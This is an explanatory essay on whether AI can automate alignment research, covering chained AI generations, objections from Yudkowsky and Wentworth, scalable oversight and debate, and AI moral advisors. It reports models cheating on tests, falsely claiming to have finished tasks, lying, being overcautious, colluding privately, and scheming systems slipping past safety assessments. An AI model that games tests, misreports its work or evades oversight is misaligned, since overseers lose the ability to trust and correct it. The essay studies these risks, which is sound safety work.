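He worries more directly about shortages of data, effort, time and computing power than about alignment research being too hard to automate, and he has no clever answer to these shortages. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of finished work. To fix the shortages, companies would need to spend the money and make the time, and the argument for the assisted path does not guarantee that they will.

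### A chain of AI generations

An alignment MVP might be only about as good as the best human experts, which would leave it far from able to certify a superintelligence. The usual proposal is to take smaller steps. People test the first system as thoroughly as they can and use it to help study a slightly more capable second one. If the second passes, it helps them test a third, and so on. OpenAI's 2022 plan took the same approach, with AI systems and people working together to align each new generation.

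Every step has to succeed. If there are ten independent steps, each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |

Ten is an arbitrary number, and nobody has measured the reliability of even one such step. But the table shows that each step in a chain must be very reliable, because a 5 per cent risk per step, which may seem tolerable, becomes a 40 per cent risk over ten steps.

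Real steps would not be independent, because each system helps to test the next. The chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's reliability given that all the earlier ones succeeded, which may be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

Suppose every generation faces the same test, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the test cannot detect a flaw that all the systems share. Otherwise, every step succeeds. Each step is then 95 per cent reliable, and so is the whole chain, which is much better than the 60 per cent for ten independent steps. However, passing the test a tenth time provides no more evidence than passing it once. Now suppose instead that small flaws build up from one generation to the next, so that reliability falls by one percentage point at each step, from 99 per cent to 90. The chain then succeeds only 57 per cent of the time.

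Shared blind spots do more harm when people run several checks on one system, hoping at least one will catch a flaw. Three independent checks that each miss one in ten flaws will together miss one in a thousand. If all three miss the same flaws, together they still miss one in ten.

The odds improve if people or AI systems can repair a failure before it spreads. With steps that are 95 per cent reliable, repairing half the failures in time raises the chain's chance of success from 60 to about 78 per cent. Clymer relies on such repair. He imagines many AI agents that watch one another for signs of slipping alignment, fix what they can and report the rest to people. Human researchers would only have to start the process well.

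A commenter objected that agents trained to look well behaved will do so whatever their aims are. The commenter added that many would have muddled aims, and that a group of such agents might not correct one another towards what their trainers wanted. Clymer replied that people have muddled aims too, yet their institutions often correct themselves over time. This is somewhat reassuring, but these corrections have often taken decades, and institutions could learn from their failures because people survived them.

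### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people would not get the chance to learn in this way. He gave his reasons in a long list of dangers in 2022. *AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, is a later edition of that list. Engineers normally learn what works by trying things and watching some of them fail, but the first badly aligned system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. People can study weaker systems beforehand, but he expects some problems to appear only in dangerous ones.

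A developer could avoid this by building only weak systems, but other developers would catch up and build strong ones. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five more will be able to. He concludes that somebody must use an AI system to do something that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how much power the task would take. He argues that a system weak enough to be safe couldn't do anything on that scale, and that if people could do it themselves, they wouldn't need to wait for AI.

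Yudkowsky argues that people also could not make a strong system safe by checking its plan before they carry it out. If the system has found a way to do what people could not, it has used facts about the world that they don't know, so they cannot trace all the plan's consequences. If people can trace them all, the system is weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no AI output is both decisive and checkable by people.

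He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also says he would accept a powerful system that did its decisive task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The argument about checking is stronger against plans of action than against research. People often can't foresee everything that will follow from a result, but they can still test whether it is correct. In Carlsmith's example, someone may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very large number but can easily check them by multiplying. His alignment MVP would also work at roughly the level of top human experts, so it could be useful without producing anything people can't follow.

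Carlsmith grants that nobody can safely run the most important test, giving a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over and seeing what it does. But he points out that people make reliable predictions about situations they have never observed. He can be confident, for example, that a friend handed a butcher's knife won't stab him. The comparison is weaker for superintelligences because no one has experience of them comparable to what people know about one another. It is weaker still if a system might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

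However, even if better checking lets a laboratory prove that its method works, a rival that catches up can ignore it. Carlsmith accepts this, and considers "capability restraint", his term for deliberately slowing or halting AI progress, extremely important even for people who have an alignment MVP. His reply therefore answers Yudkowsky's point about checkable results better than Yudkowsky's point about competition.

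Yudkowsky also doubts that people can recognise good alignment research. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he said people had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. Both men were honest and human, and people still could not tell who was right. Yudkowsky asked how they would do any better with an AI system, which might be lying.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) argues that the problem with delegating alignment research to AI lies with the people delegating it. He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research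 to AI systems to behave like this client.

An ignorant client may misunderstand a good expert. He may also fail to hire one, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. Similarly, trainers who don't understand alignment will reward an AI system for work that only sounds expert. Worst of all, the client may never find out, in which case engineers can't improve the system in their usual way, by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

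In an example from Wentworth, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting which words would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. Wentworth thinks many people who want to delegate alignment research to AI would catch this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

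Better design might prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth tells a story about a bomber whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. Putting a small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But the designers had to know which mistake the pilots were making, and in alignment, identifying the mistakes requires the expertise that is missing. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about the hard parts of alignment themselves. He thinks even partial knowledge should help, because a client who knows somewhat more will usually catch somewhat more mistakes.

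His objection is too broad as a general rule. People constantly buy work they could not do themselves, from legal advice to heart surgery, and much of it is good. A reviewer of Wentworth's post added that an idea is usually easier to understand than to invent. If that were false, even a person who had completely solved alignment could not convince anyone else. The reviewer still thought that delegation would work only for cautious people who moved one step at a time and had strong protections against deception. A reckless laboratory might get a reckless plan from its own AI system and follow it.

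People who buy legal advice or heart surgery also have evidence of quality that alignment researchers lack. Patients who know no medicine can rely on survival rates, professional licences and the opinions of other surgeons. There is no data yet on how well methods of aligning a superintelligence work.

Carlsmith's answer to this, for research that people can test, is that repeated experiments can serve some of the purpose that survival rates serve for patients. He adds that the problem is not special to alignment. AI systems that flatter or cheat their users also hinder companies that want them to write software or cure diseases, so the companies have strong reasons to find remedies. But a cheating model that ruins an ordinary training run wastes money and time, while one that ruins a safety argument may do much more harm. For conceptual research, Carlsmith largely shares Wentworth's worry.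 He plans to begin where the client can see the results and to become a better client along the way, which is close to Wentworth's own advice. They differ more about how much of the problem experiments can address.

### Doing without AI researchers

Carlsmith also considers how people might succeed without automating alignment research. The problem might be easy enough for existing researchers to solve, or dangerous AI might be far enough away that they have time to solve it even if it is hard. Either would be welcome, but people can't choose to make it happen.

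People could, at least in principle, choose a long international pause. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI calls for all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. OpenAI also called for "extreme caution" in September 2026. It said it would unilaterally withhold further scaling when necessary, and pointed to a need for broader intervention.

Having AI systems help with alignment research is supposed to save time. A pause would instead give human researchers more time, but governments would have to maintain the pause for as long as the research took. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that an agreement among the most powerful developers would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. He thought that even with no deadline, having to succeed on the first dangerous try would be a terrible challenge.

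People could also use the time to enhance human researchers. Carlsmith discusses biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation (running a detailed model of a person's brain on a computer). These methods are attractive because an enhanced person might be much better at alignment research and still have human values, so nobody would have to work out how to instill them. Most of the methods would be slow to develop, and biological researchers would still need sleep and years of training. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, but the technology does not exist, and people might need AI systems to help invent it.

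That help could be dangerous too. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky, who suggests that an AI system might study biology to find ways to make adults more intelligent, but adds that even this would probably be fatal. Anyone who chooses enhanced humans because they believe that even an alignment MVP could not solve the problem also has to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

Carlsmith supports careful work on these alternatives but thinks it unwise to rely on any of them. They can also be pursued alongside the assisted path. AI systems that fall well short of an alignment MVP might produce evidence that more advanced ones are dangerous, which could persuade governments to agree to a pause.

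### The dispute over how much remains

How much people need AI's help with alignment depends on how much of the problem is left. In early 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that some researchers had become much more relaxed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

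Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and seem to pick up a fair understanding of human values from it. AI progress has also been fairly smooth, so Garriga-Alonso expects developers to fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. Both points are encouraging, but a system can understand people's values without acting on them, and developers can learn only from the failures they notice.

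Leike has also become more hopeful, though less so. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He recalled that some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had behaved badly. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. He told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

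Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models pretty well aligned, and would find it a close choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of an average person. But he thinks that the crucial difficulty is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that researchers have hardly faced it yet. One commenter on the post replied that today's AI systems already provide evidence about the difficult parts, because they show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. This counts against the idea that every intelligent system must be ruthless, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could catch a mistake by a system that understood its work better than they did.

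Alignment can also improve while the danger grows. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose an AI system fails half as often per task as its predecessor, but does twice as many tasks, and each failure does twice the harm. The expected harm then doubles, even though the new system is better aligned by any ordinary measure.

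Other researchers think the outcome depends mainly on how hard people try. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, has said that safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer".

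Großmann goes much further than the other doubters and argues that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. He uses "solvable" strictly, to mean that alignment can be guaranteed under whatever conditions a system meets. Agarwal's proofs count against such a guarantee. When Leike calls alignment solvable, he presumably means that people can make the systems they actually build safe enough, so both could be right.

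In response to "safe enough", Großmann argues that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. That may be acceptable for bad restaurant recommendations, which do little harm, but even one successful attempt to take over would be too many. He also considers a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) to combine a model of the world, a written safety specification and a program that checks a system against both. The guarantee would depend on the model of the world being accurate, which is hard to ensure in an open and changing environment.

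This criticism is weaker against an alignment MVP than against a superintelligence. A research assistant could work under restrictions, with people reading its results before anyone acted on them. Those restrictions would be much harder to keep for the more capable systems at the end of the chain if people wanted to use them widely.

Großmann's claim that alignment is not sufficient applies more directly to the assistant, because a laboratory would probably run many copies together. He cites experiments by Nakamura and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents a shared cooperative objective. Agents that could communicate privately sometimes pursued conflicting goals, even without any instruction to collude, and the group did worse. Großmann notes that none of the studies he cites on this point shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Still, a laboratory that had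 carefully tested one research agent would also have to test the whole team.

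## Research errors that human reviewers would miss

A laboratory could test all its research agents, correctly find that none is scheming, and still draw a disastrous conclusion from their work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest mistakes could be enough to cause this. The paper, written by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people test the next.

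Each round of that plan ends in what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is safe, based on all the evidence. They count a system as safe if it isn't scheming. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. It has to be calibrated, so if researchers give each of a hundred systems a 1 per cent chance of scheming, about one should be scheming. It also has to show a low risk before anyone deploys the system. If the system will do alignment research itself, people must also estimate how well they will be able to judge that research.

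Bowkis and colleagues worry that research on aligning the next system could look convincing and produce a low risk estimate that is badly wrong. They worry less about researchers finding no way to align it, because the researchers would then know they had failed and could stop.

### Which tasks people can supervise

Leike distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an alignment experiment. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

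Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact rules for deciding. In alignment research, judging whether a chatbot insulted a user is probably similar. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed, because a second or third reviewer may then repeat the first one's mistake.

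Bowkis and colleagues find three such tasks especially important in alignment research:

- Judging what a test reveals. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous system's behaviour directly, so they use honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms" (models that they have deliberately given a flaw). Someone then has to decide how much the results reveal about the system that matters.
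- Combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.
- Steering the research, which includes deciding whether an approach is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole has left something out.

People who delegate only well-defined tasks to AI still hand over some of the hard judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what happens, and decide what to report. Each choice affects what a human reader concludes. By January 2026, according to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was already writing almost all research code and doing most of the transcript reading.

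Leike accepts that fuzzy tasks, such as telling a promising research idea from a dull one, may become a bottleneck. People would at least notice a bottleneck because it would slow the research down, but the research would continue at full speed if agents did the fuzzy tasks badly and nobody noticed.

### How this compares with Carlsmith's classification

Carlsmith's three kinds of research differ in how people can evaluate them. People can judge "number go up" research by a single score, "normal science" by experiments and proofs, and "conceptual research" only by thinking and arguing. The categories don't depend on how hard an idea was to invent. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

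| Carlsmith's kind of research | An example from alignment | Kinds of task it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Number go up | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on tests | Mostly crisp, though someone must judge whether the rate still measures the right thing |
| Normal science | Finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere | Crisp experiments, with fuzzy choices about design and interpretation |
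| Conceptual research | Working out how an untested kind of system might become dangerous | Mostly fuzzy, and often hard to supervise |

Both classifications depend on how well people can check the work, and both put the final safety assessment near the difficult end. They differ on normal science, which Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating because scientists have a good record of evaluating it. He thinks alignment researchers are even better placed than biologists or physicists, since they can look inside their models and run experiments at computer speed.

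That optimism is reasonable for the experiments themselves. Researchers can establish that training on insecure code made certain models misbehave, and others can repeat the result. But the experiment is useful for a safety assessment only if someone can say what it implies about a much more capable system, and the scientists' good record is less reassuring for that inference. A project that Carlsmith would call normal science can therefore contain a hard-to-supervise task where its results matter most.

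### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to catch fewer of the mistakes AI agents make.

One reason reviewers would miss errors is optimisation pressure. If people train an agent by rewarding research they approve of, the agent learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones they miss. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four researchers, compared this on the 80,000 Hours podcast to a Go program that trains against a single weak opponent. The program learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a decent amateur player, said his own game suffers in the same way when he plays too many weak opponents.

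Some current evidence fits the idea that training can reward the appearance of success. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. But people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. It is still a prediction that the remaining errors will be ones reviewers can't see.

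Agents may also make alien mistakes, which a human colleague would be unlikely to make and a reviewer might not think to look for. An agent might, hypothetically, save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. Subtler leaks are also plausible. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing, so a model might be able to tell from the style of a test that another AI system wrote it. Their finding suggests that such a leak could happen, but it is little evidence of how often reviewers would miss one.

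Another concern is that AI agents may make the same mistakes as each other. Ten copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so if their training gave too much reward to tidy results, all ten will tend to favour tidy results. Human research groups have different backgrounds, and some would enjoy proving the others wrong. But human researchers also follow fashions and read the same papers, and the paper contains no estimate of how much more the agents' mistakes would overlap than theirs.

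The volume of research may make matters worse. If reviewers catch 90% of flawed papers, they miss one a year when they receive ten flawed papers, and a hundred when they receive a thousand. They would probably miss even more than a hundred, because they would have less time for each paper. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. The review offers real evidence about people, but from medical computing rather than alignment research.

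Finally, an AI system might offer an argument that nobody can follow. After studying millions of training runs, it might conclude that a certain pattern of internal activity means a model isn't scheming, but be unable to explain the pattern in concepts people have. If the conclusion were wrong, a reviewer would have no way to find the mistake. This is a worry about future systems. Misbehaviour in current systems is often easy to catch because the system writes down what it intends or does something obviously deceptive.

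Any of these mistakes could spread further once agents invent their own measures of progress. Today people usually choose the measure and agents try to improve the score. If an agent chose a flawed measure and reviewers accepted it, every later study that used it would have the same flaw.

### Why later research may not correct the mistake

Science often progresses despite bad judgement. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs of it and found none, and in 1905 Einstein's special theory of relativity removed the need for it. The physicists had been wrong for decades, but they could test the idea, and nobody died from their mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that this process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

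Alignment researchers can correct many of their mistakes by trial and error. If a test for dishonesty misses a lie that somebody planted in a weak model, they can improve the test and try again. But they cannot safely check whether good results on such tests predict good behaviour by a system that could do great harm. They would have to deploy the system to find out and, as Yudkowsky argued, a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

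Not every mistaken safety assessment would be fatal, since people might catch a clumsy scheming system in time. But relying on this would be unwise, because each generation in the plan is more capable than the last.

### How ten good papers can mislead

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it reports its uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant behaves like one of the characters it learned to imitate from human writing. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers fails.

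They put no numbers on this example, so the following ones are invented as an illustration. Suppose researchers begin with a 20 per cent chance that the system is scheming. The odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them divide the odds by 2¹⁰, which is 1,024:

0.25 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.00024, or a chance of about 0.02 per cent.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the papers show nothing, because a scheming system would have produced the same good results as a safe one. Imagine 10,000 situations like this. In 8,000 the system is safe and gets good results. In the other 2,000 it is scheming. The assumption holds in 1,800 of those, and the ten papers expose all but about two of the schemers. In the remaining 200 the assumption is false and every schemer gets good results.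 So about 202 of the 8,202 systems with good results are scheming, or 2.5 per cent. The same calculation in odds is:

0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025, or a chance of about 2.5 per cent.

The true risk is a hundred times what the researchers would calculate if they thought the papers were independent. More papers of the same kind would hardly reduce the true risk.

| Number of papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
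|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

A study of the assumption itself would be far more useful. If it cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the risk after ten papers would fall to about 0.3 per cent. But researchers can commission that study only if they know they are relying on the assumption.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as a technique that two papers both use. Others are harder to find because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, toss two coins and write down each result and whether they match. Any two of these three notes are unrelated, but together they determine the third. A researcher who compared papers two at a time would miss this kind of connection. Connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned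 to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw networks that record which pieces of evidence depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, though a network can only include connections someone has thought of. Researchers could also ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most. That would make the evidence easier to combine, but they would have to trust the agent's choice, and choosing papers is another task that is hard to supervise.

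### Training on easier tasks

Training agents directly on human approval won't fix these errors, because approval is unreliable on these tasks. A possible remedy is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill generalising to those they can't judge.

Suppose people want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't easily score such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can score. In learning to do this, the agent may come to understand what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests measure something other than honesty, the agent may only learn to predict that instead. People would struggle to tell which had happened, because they couldn't reliably judge the agent's new experiments.

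Language models already write well, but their success at this task, which is also fuzzy, doesn't show that an agent's judgement will carry over to questions on which its trainers are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are fairly good at recognising good writing, so trainers could reward it directly.

Irving distrusts generalisation partly because of his experience at DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that his team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer objected that more capable models would generalise better. Irving agreed they might, but said a recent Claude model had treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These are anecdotes, and the second is only about excessive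 caution, but they show that good behaviour in one area can fail to carry over to another that looks closely related.

Carlsmith suggests a way to gather better evidence when people can judge, say, physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model at level 1 and test it at level 2. Success would be some evidence that the model will also cope with level 3, though the strength of that evidence depends on whether the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. Irving expects an abrupt change when AI systems pass human ability, and none of today's data comes from beyond that point. To rule out such a change, researchers would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it or a way to judge the harder tasks.

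### Helping people judge harder work

Scalable oversight aims to provide the second of these. Its methods, often using AI, help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. Many of them divide a difficult question into easier ones. In AI debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, so a human judge may only have to decide whether that step is sound.

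Some of the smaller questions in a safety assessment will still be hard. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next system, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues say that dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

Recombining the answers causes a further problem. The conclusion of a logical argument follows if every step is sound, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. As the ten papers show, a judge who gets every part right can still reach the wrong total by overlooking what the parts have in common. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not handle this satisfactorily.

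In a debate, a dishonest debater can also win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side can find the flaw in it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this problem came up at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who had not seen the context and didn't know the answers. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the other would reply that anyone who knew of one should be able to point to it. Barnes had fixed several earlier problems with the rules, but she got stuck on this one. Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution, and that other methods of scalable oversight could run into the same difficulty. He also said that current models can keep up such a debate for only a few turns before their accuracy falls, so experiments with them may reveal little about debates between much stronger systems.

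Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of the four researchers, have since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit organisation that plans to automate mathematical theory alongside experiments. Its founders hope that a false result will be less likely to pass two different kinds of check than one. The proofs will concern simplified models of AI, so researchers must still run experiments to find out whether the proofs apply to real systems. The founders write that they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems involved are not scheming.

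### Can experiments improve the judges first?

Carlsmith's plan to automate testable research first, and use it to improve the evaluation of the rest, might avoid some of these problems. Besides the string theory experiment, he suggests other ways to test evaluation methods. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people do better. They could ask an AI system to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. They could also build a simulated society, ask for predictions about its future, and run it forward to see which were right. In each case researchers know the answer or can obtain it, so they can measure whether an oversight method brings people closer to the truth.

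Bowkis and colleagues recommend a similar programme. They want to test oversight methods on tasks that only experts can judge, and on research finished after an agent's training cutoff. They would have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest testing whether agents can combine evidence about correlated events, which directly addresses the problem of the ten papers.

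Much of the work on errors that human reviewers would miss remains to be done. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty results without warning them, on the reasoning that people who miss simple flaws will probably miss subtle ones. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

Carlsmith has a good reply to the claim that people must be able to judge conceptual research before they can get any help with it. Experiments with known answers could show which kinds of mistakes reviewers miss and which methods help. He also needs less from those methods than it may seem, because an alignment MVP only has to match the top human experts.

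The reply is weaker for the safety assessment itself. A method that helps people find planted errors in philosophy may not help them find unplanted errors in an argument about a kind of system nobody has seen. If researchers tested a hundred oversight methods on questions with known answers, every result would still rest on the assumption that success on those questions carries over to the safety assessment. More tests of the same sort would not remove this shared assumption, which is the kind that spoiled the ten papers. The agents running the experiments would also make fuzzy choices of their own, so their mistakes could end up in the methods meant to catch them.

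People who did all the research themselves would also have to judge what their tests implied about a system they could not safely try out. They would have fewer papers to read, more varied colleagues and more familiar mistakes, but they might have far less evidence when they had to decide. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to distrust a low estimate of risk that rests on a large body of research done by AI. Whether that estimate would be worse than one people could produce alone in the same time depends on how many errors each would contain, which the paper does not measure.

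## Proposals for AI systems that advise people on moral questions

Someone who asks an AI system for moral advice may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and someone who reviews the system's research has much the same problem. Philosophers have proposed designs that try to avoid this. In some, the system works from the user's own values, which gives her a standard for judging its advice. In others, the system asks her questions and gives no advice.

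Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an early AI system for moral advice in 2015. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe several of its functions. A monitor would watch for conditions in which people reason badly, such as stress or lack of sleep, so that the user could put off her decision. An organizer would track the moral goals she set herself and alert her to those she had not met. A prompter would ask her a series of questions, such as whether an act would break a promise or leave her ashamed. The system could also recommend what to do once she had picked her values from a list and ranked them.

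### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, developed the last of these functions. They start with someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup, but uses the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the rubbish from the nearest bin goes. People also misjudge cases through prejudice, and sometimes they know what they ought to do but lack the will. Advice can help with ignorance and inconsistency, but it helps much less with a weak will.

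The advisor is modeled on the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth used to explain what moral statements mean. In his theory, calling an act right means roughly that such an observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. He has no personal stake in the matter, is dispassionate, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person.

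No human being fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Their artificial advisor's verdicts depend on the user's principles ("if these are your principles, you ought to do this"), whereas Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict. This change is partly practical, because no real system can use every fact, and the user's principles provide a way to select the relevant ones. It is also meant to respect the user's autonomy.

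The advisor would work in four steps:

1. The user supplies her moral criteria. If she cannot state them, the system asks what she would think right in various situations and works out rules from her answers.
2. The system collects the facts that bear on those criteria.
3. It estimates the results of each option and how well each one meets the criteria.
4. It recommends the best option, and may rank the others as well.

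The user then decides. An app from the Humane Eating Project in the United States already did a small part of this by finding restaurants that served vegan or vegetarian food or humanely raised meat.

### The Socratic assistant

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that users of such an advisor have little to do once they have entered their values. They need not understand how the system derived its recommendation from those values, so without it they would decide no better than before. They may also be reluctant to revise a value once an apparently reliable machine has been acting on it. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

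Lara's alternative, SocrAI, extends an assistant he had designed with Jan Deckers. The user must propose an answer first. SocrAI then checks the facts behind her answer, the meaning of its main terms and the logic of her argument, and compares her position with those of the major ethical theories. When it finds a weakness, it asks her about it, and she either defends or changes her answer. SocrAI has no moral code of its own and gives no verdict.

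Lara would also let the AI system warn a user when she is too tired to think well, and let it use virtual reality to show her how a situation looks to someone else. He limits this to "cognitive" empathy, which means understanding what another person thinks and feels without sharing the feeling.

A human teacher could use the same method. Lara thought software would have the advantage in speed, stamina and availability, but in 2021 he still found human teachers much better at conversation. Language models have since removed most of that difference. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, nevertheless knew of no tool developed specifically to make people more moral, and described all the proposals as speculative. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an attempt to build such a tool from several language models.

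### One decision under three designs

Berber sorts the proposals into three classes. A substitutive system makes moral decisions for people, a value-driven system applies values they have chosen, and a value-open system helps them reason without starting from a fixed set of values. She asks whether each would improve people's conduct, preserve their autonomy, and leave their moral skills intact. She defines autonomy as freedom from coercion, the freedom to do wrong, and acting on one's own beliefs and values.

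Suppose Ruth has to decide whether to move her father into a care home. He is 82, has fallen twice this winter, and once made her promise never to put him in a home. She has a job and two children. The hospital wants to discharge him on Monday.

A substitutive system would weigh the medical records, the costs and the promise by its own standards and tell Ruth to book the room, leaving her only to carry out the instruction. Her father might benefit if the system's moral judgement were better than hers, and on that assumption Berber rates this class as highly effective. But the only freedom Ruth would keep is freedom from coercion, and she would lose that too if the law required her to obey. When her father asked why he was there, she could say only that the system had decided. Few philosophers defend such systems as practical proposals, though Eric Dietrich argued in 2001 that ethical robots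 should replace human beings altogether.

A value-driven system would ask Ruth how much she cares about her father's safety, his wishes, and the effect on the rest of the family. Suppose she gives them weights of 50, 20 and 30 per cent, and the system gives three options scores out of ten.

| Option | Safety | His wishes | Effect on family | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7.1 |
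| His own home, with visiting carers | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4.8 |
| A flat with nurses on call | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

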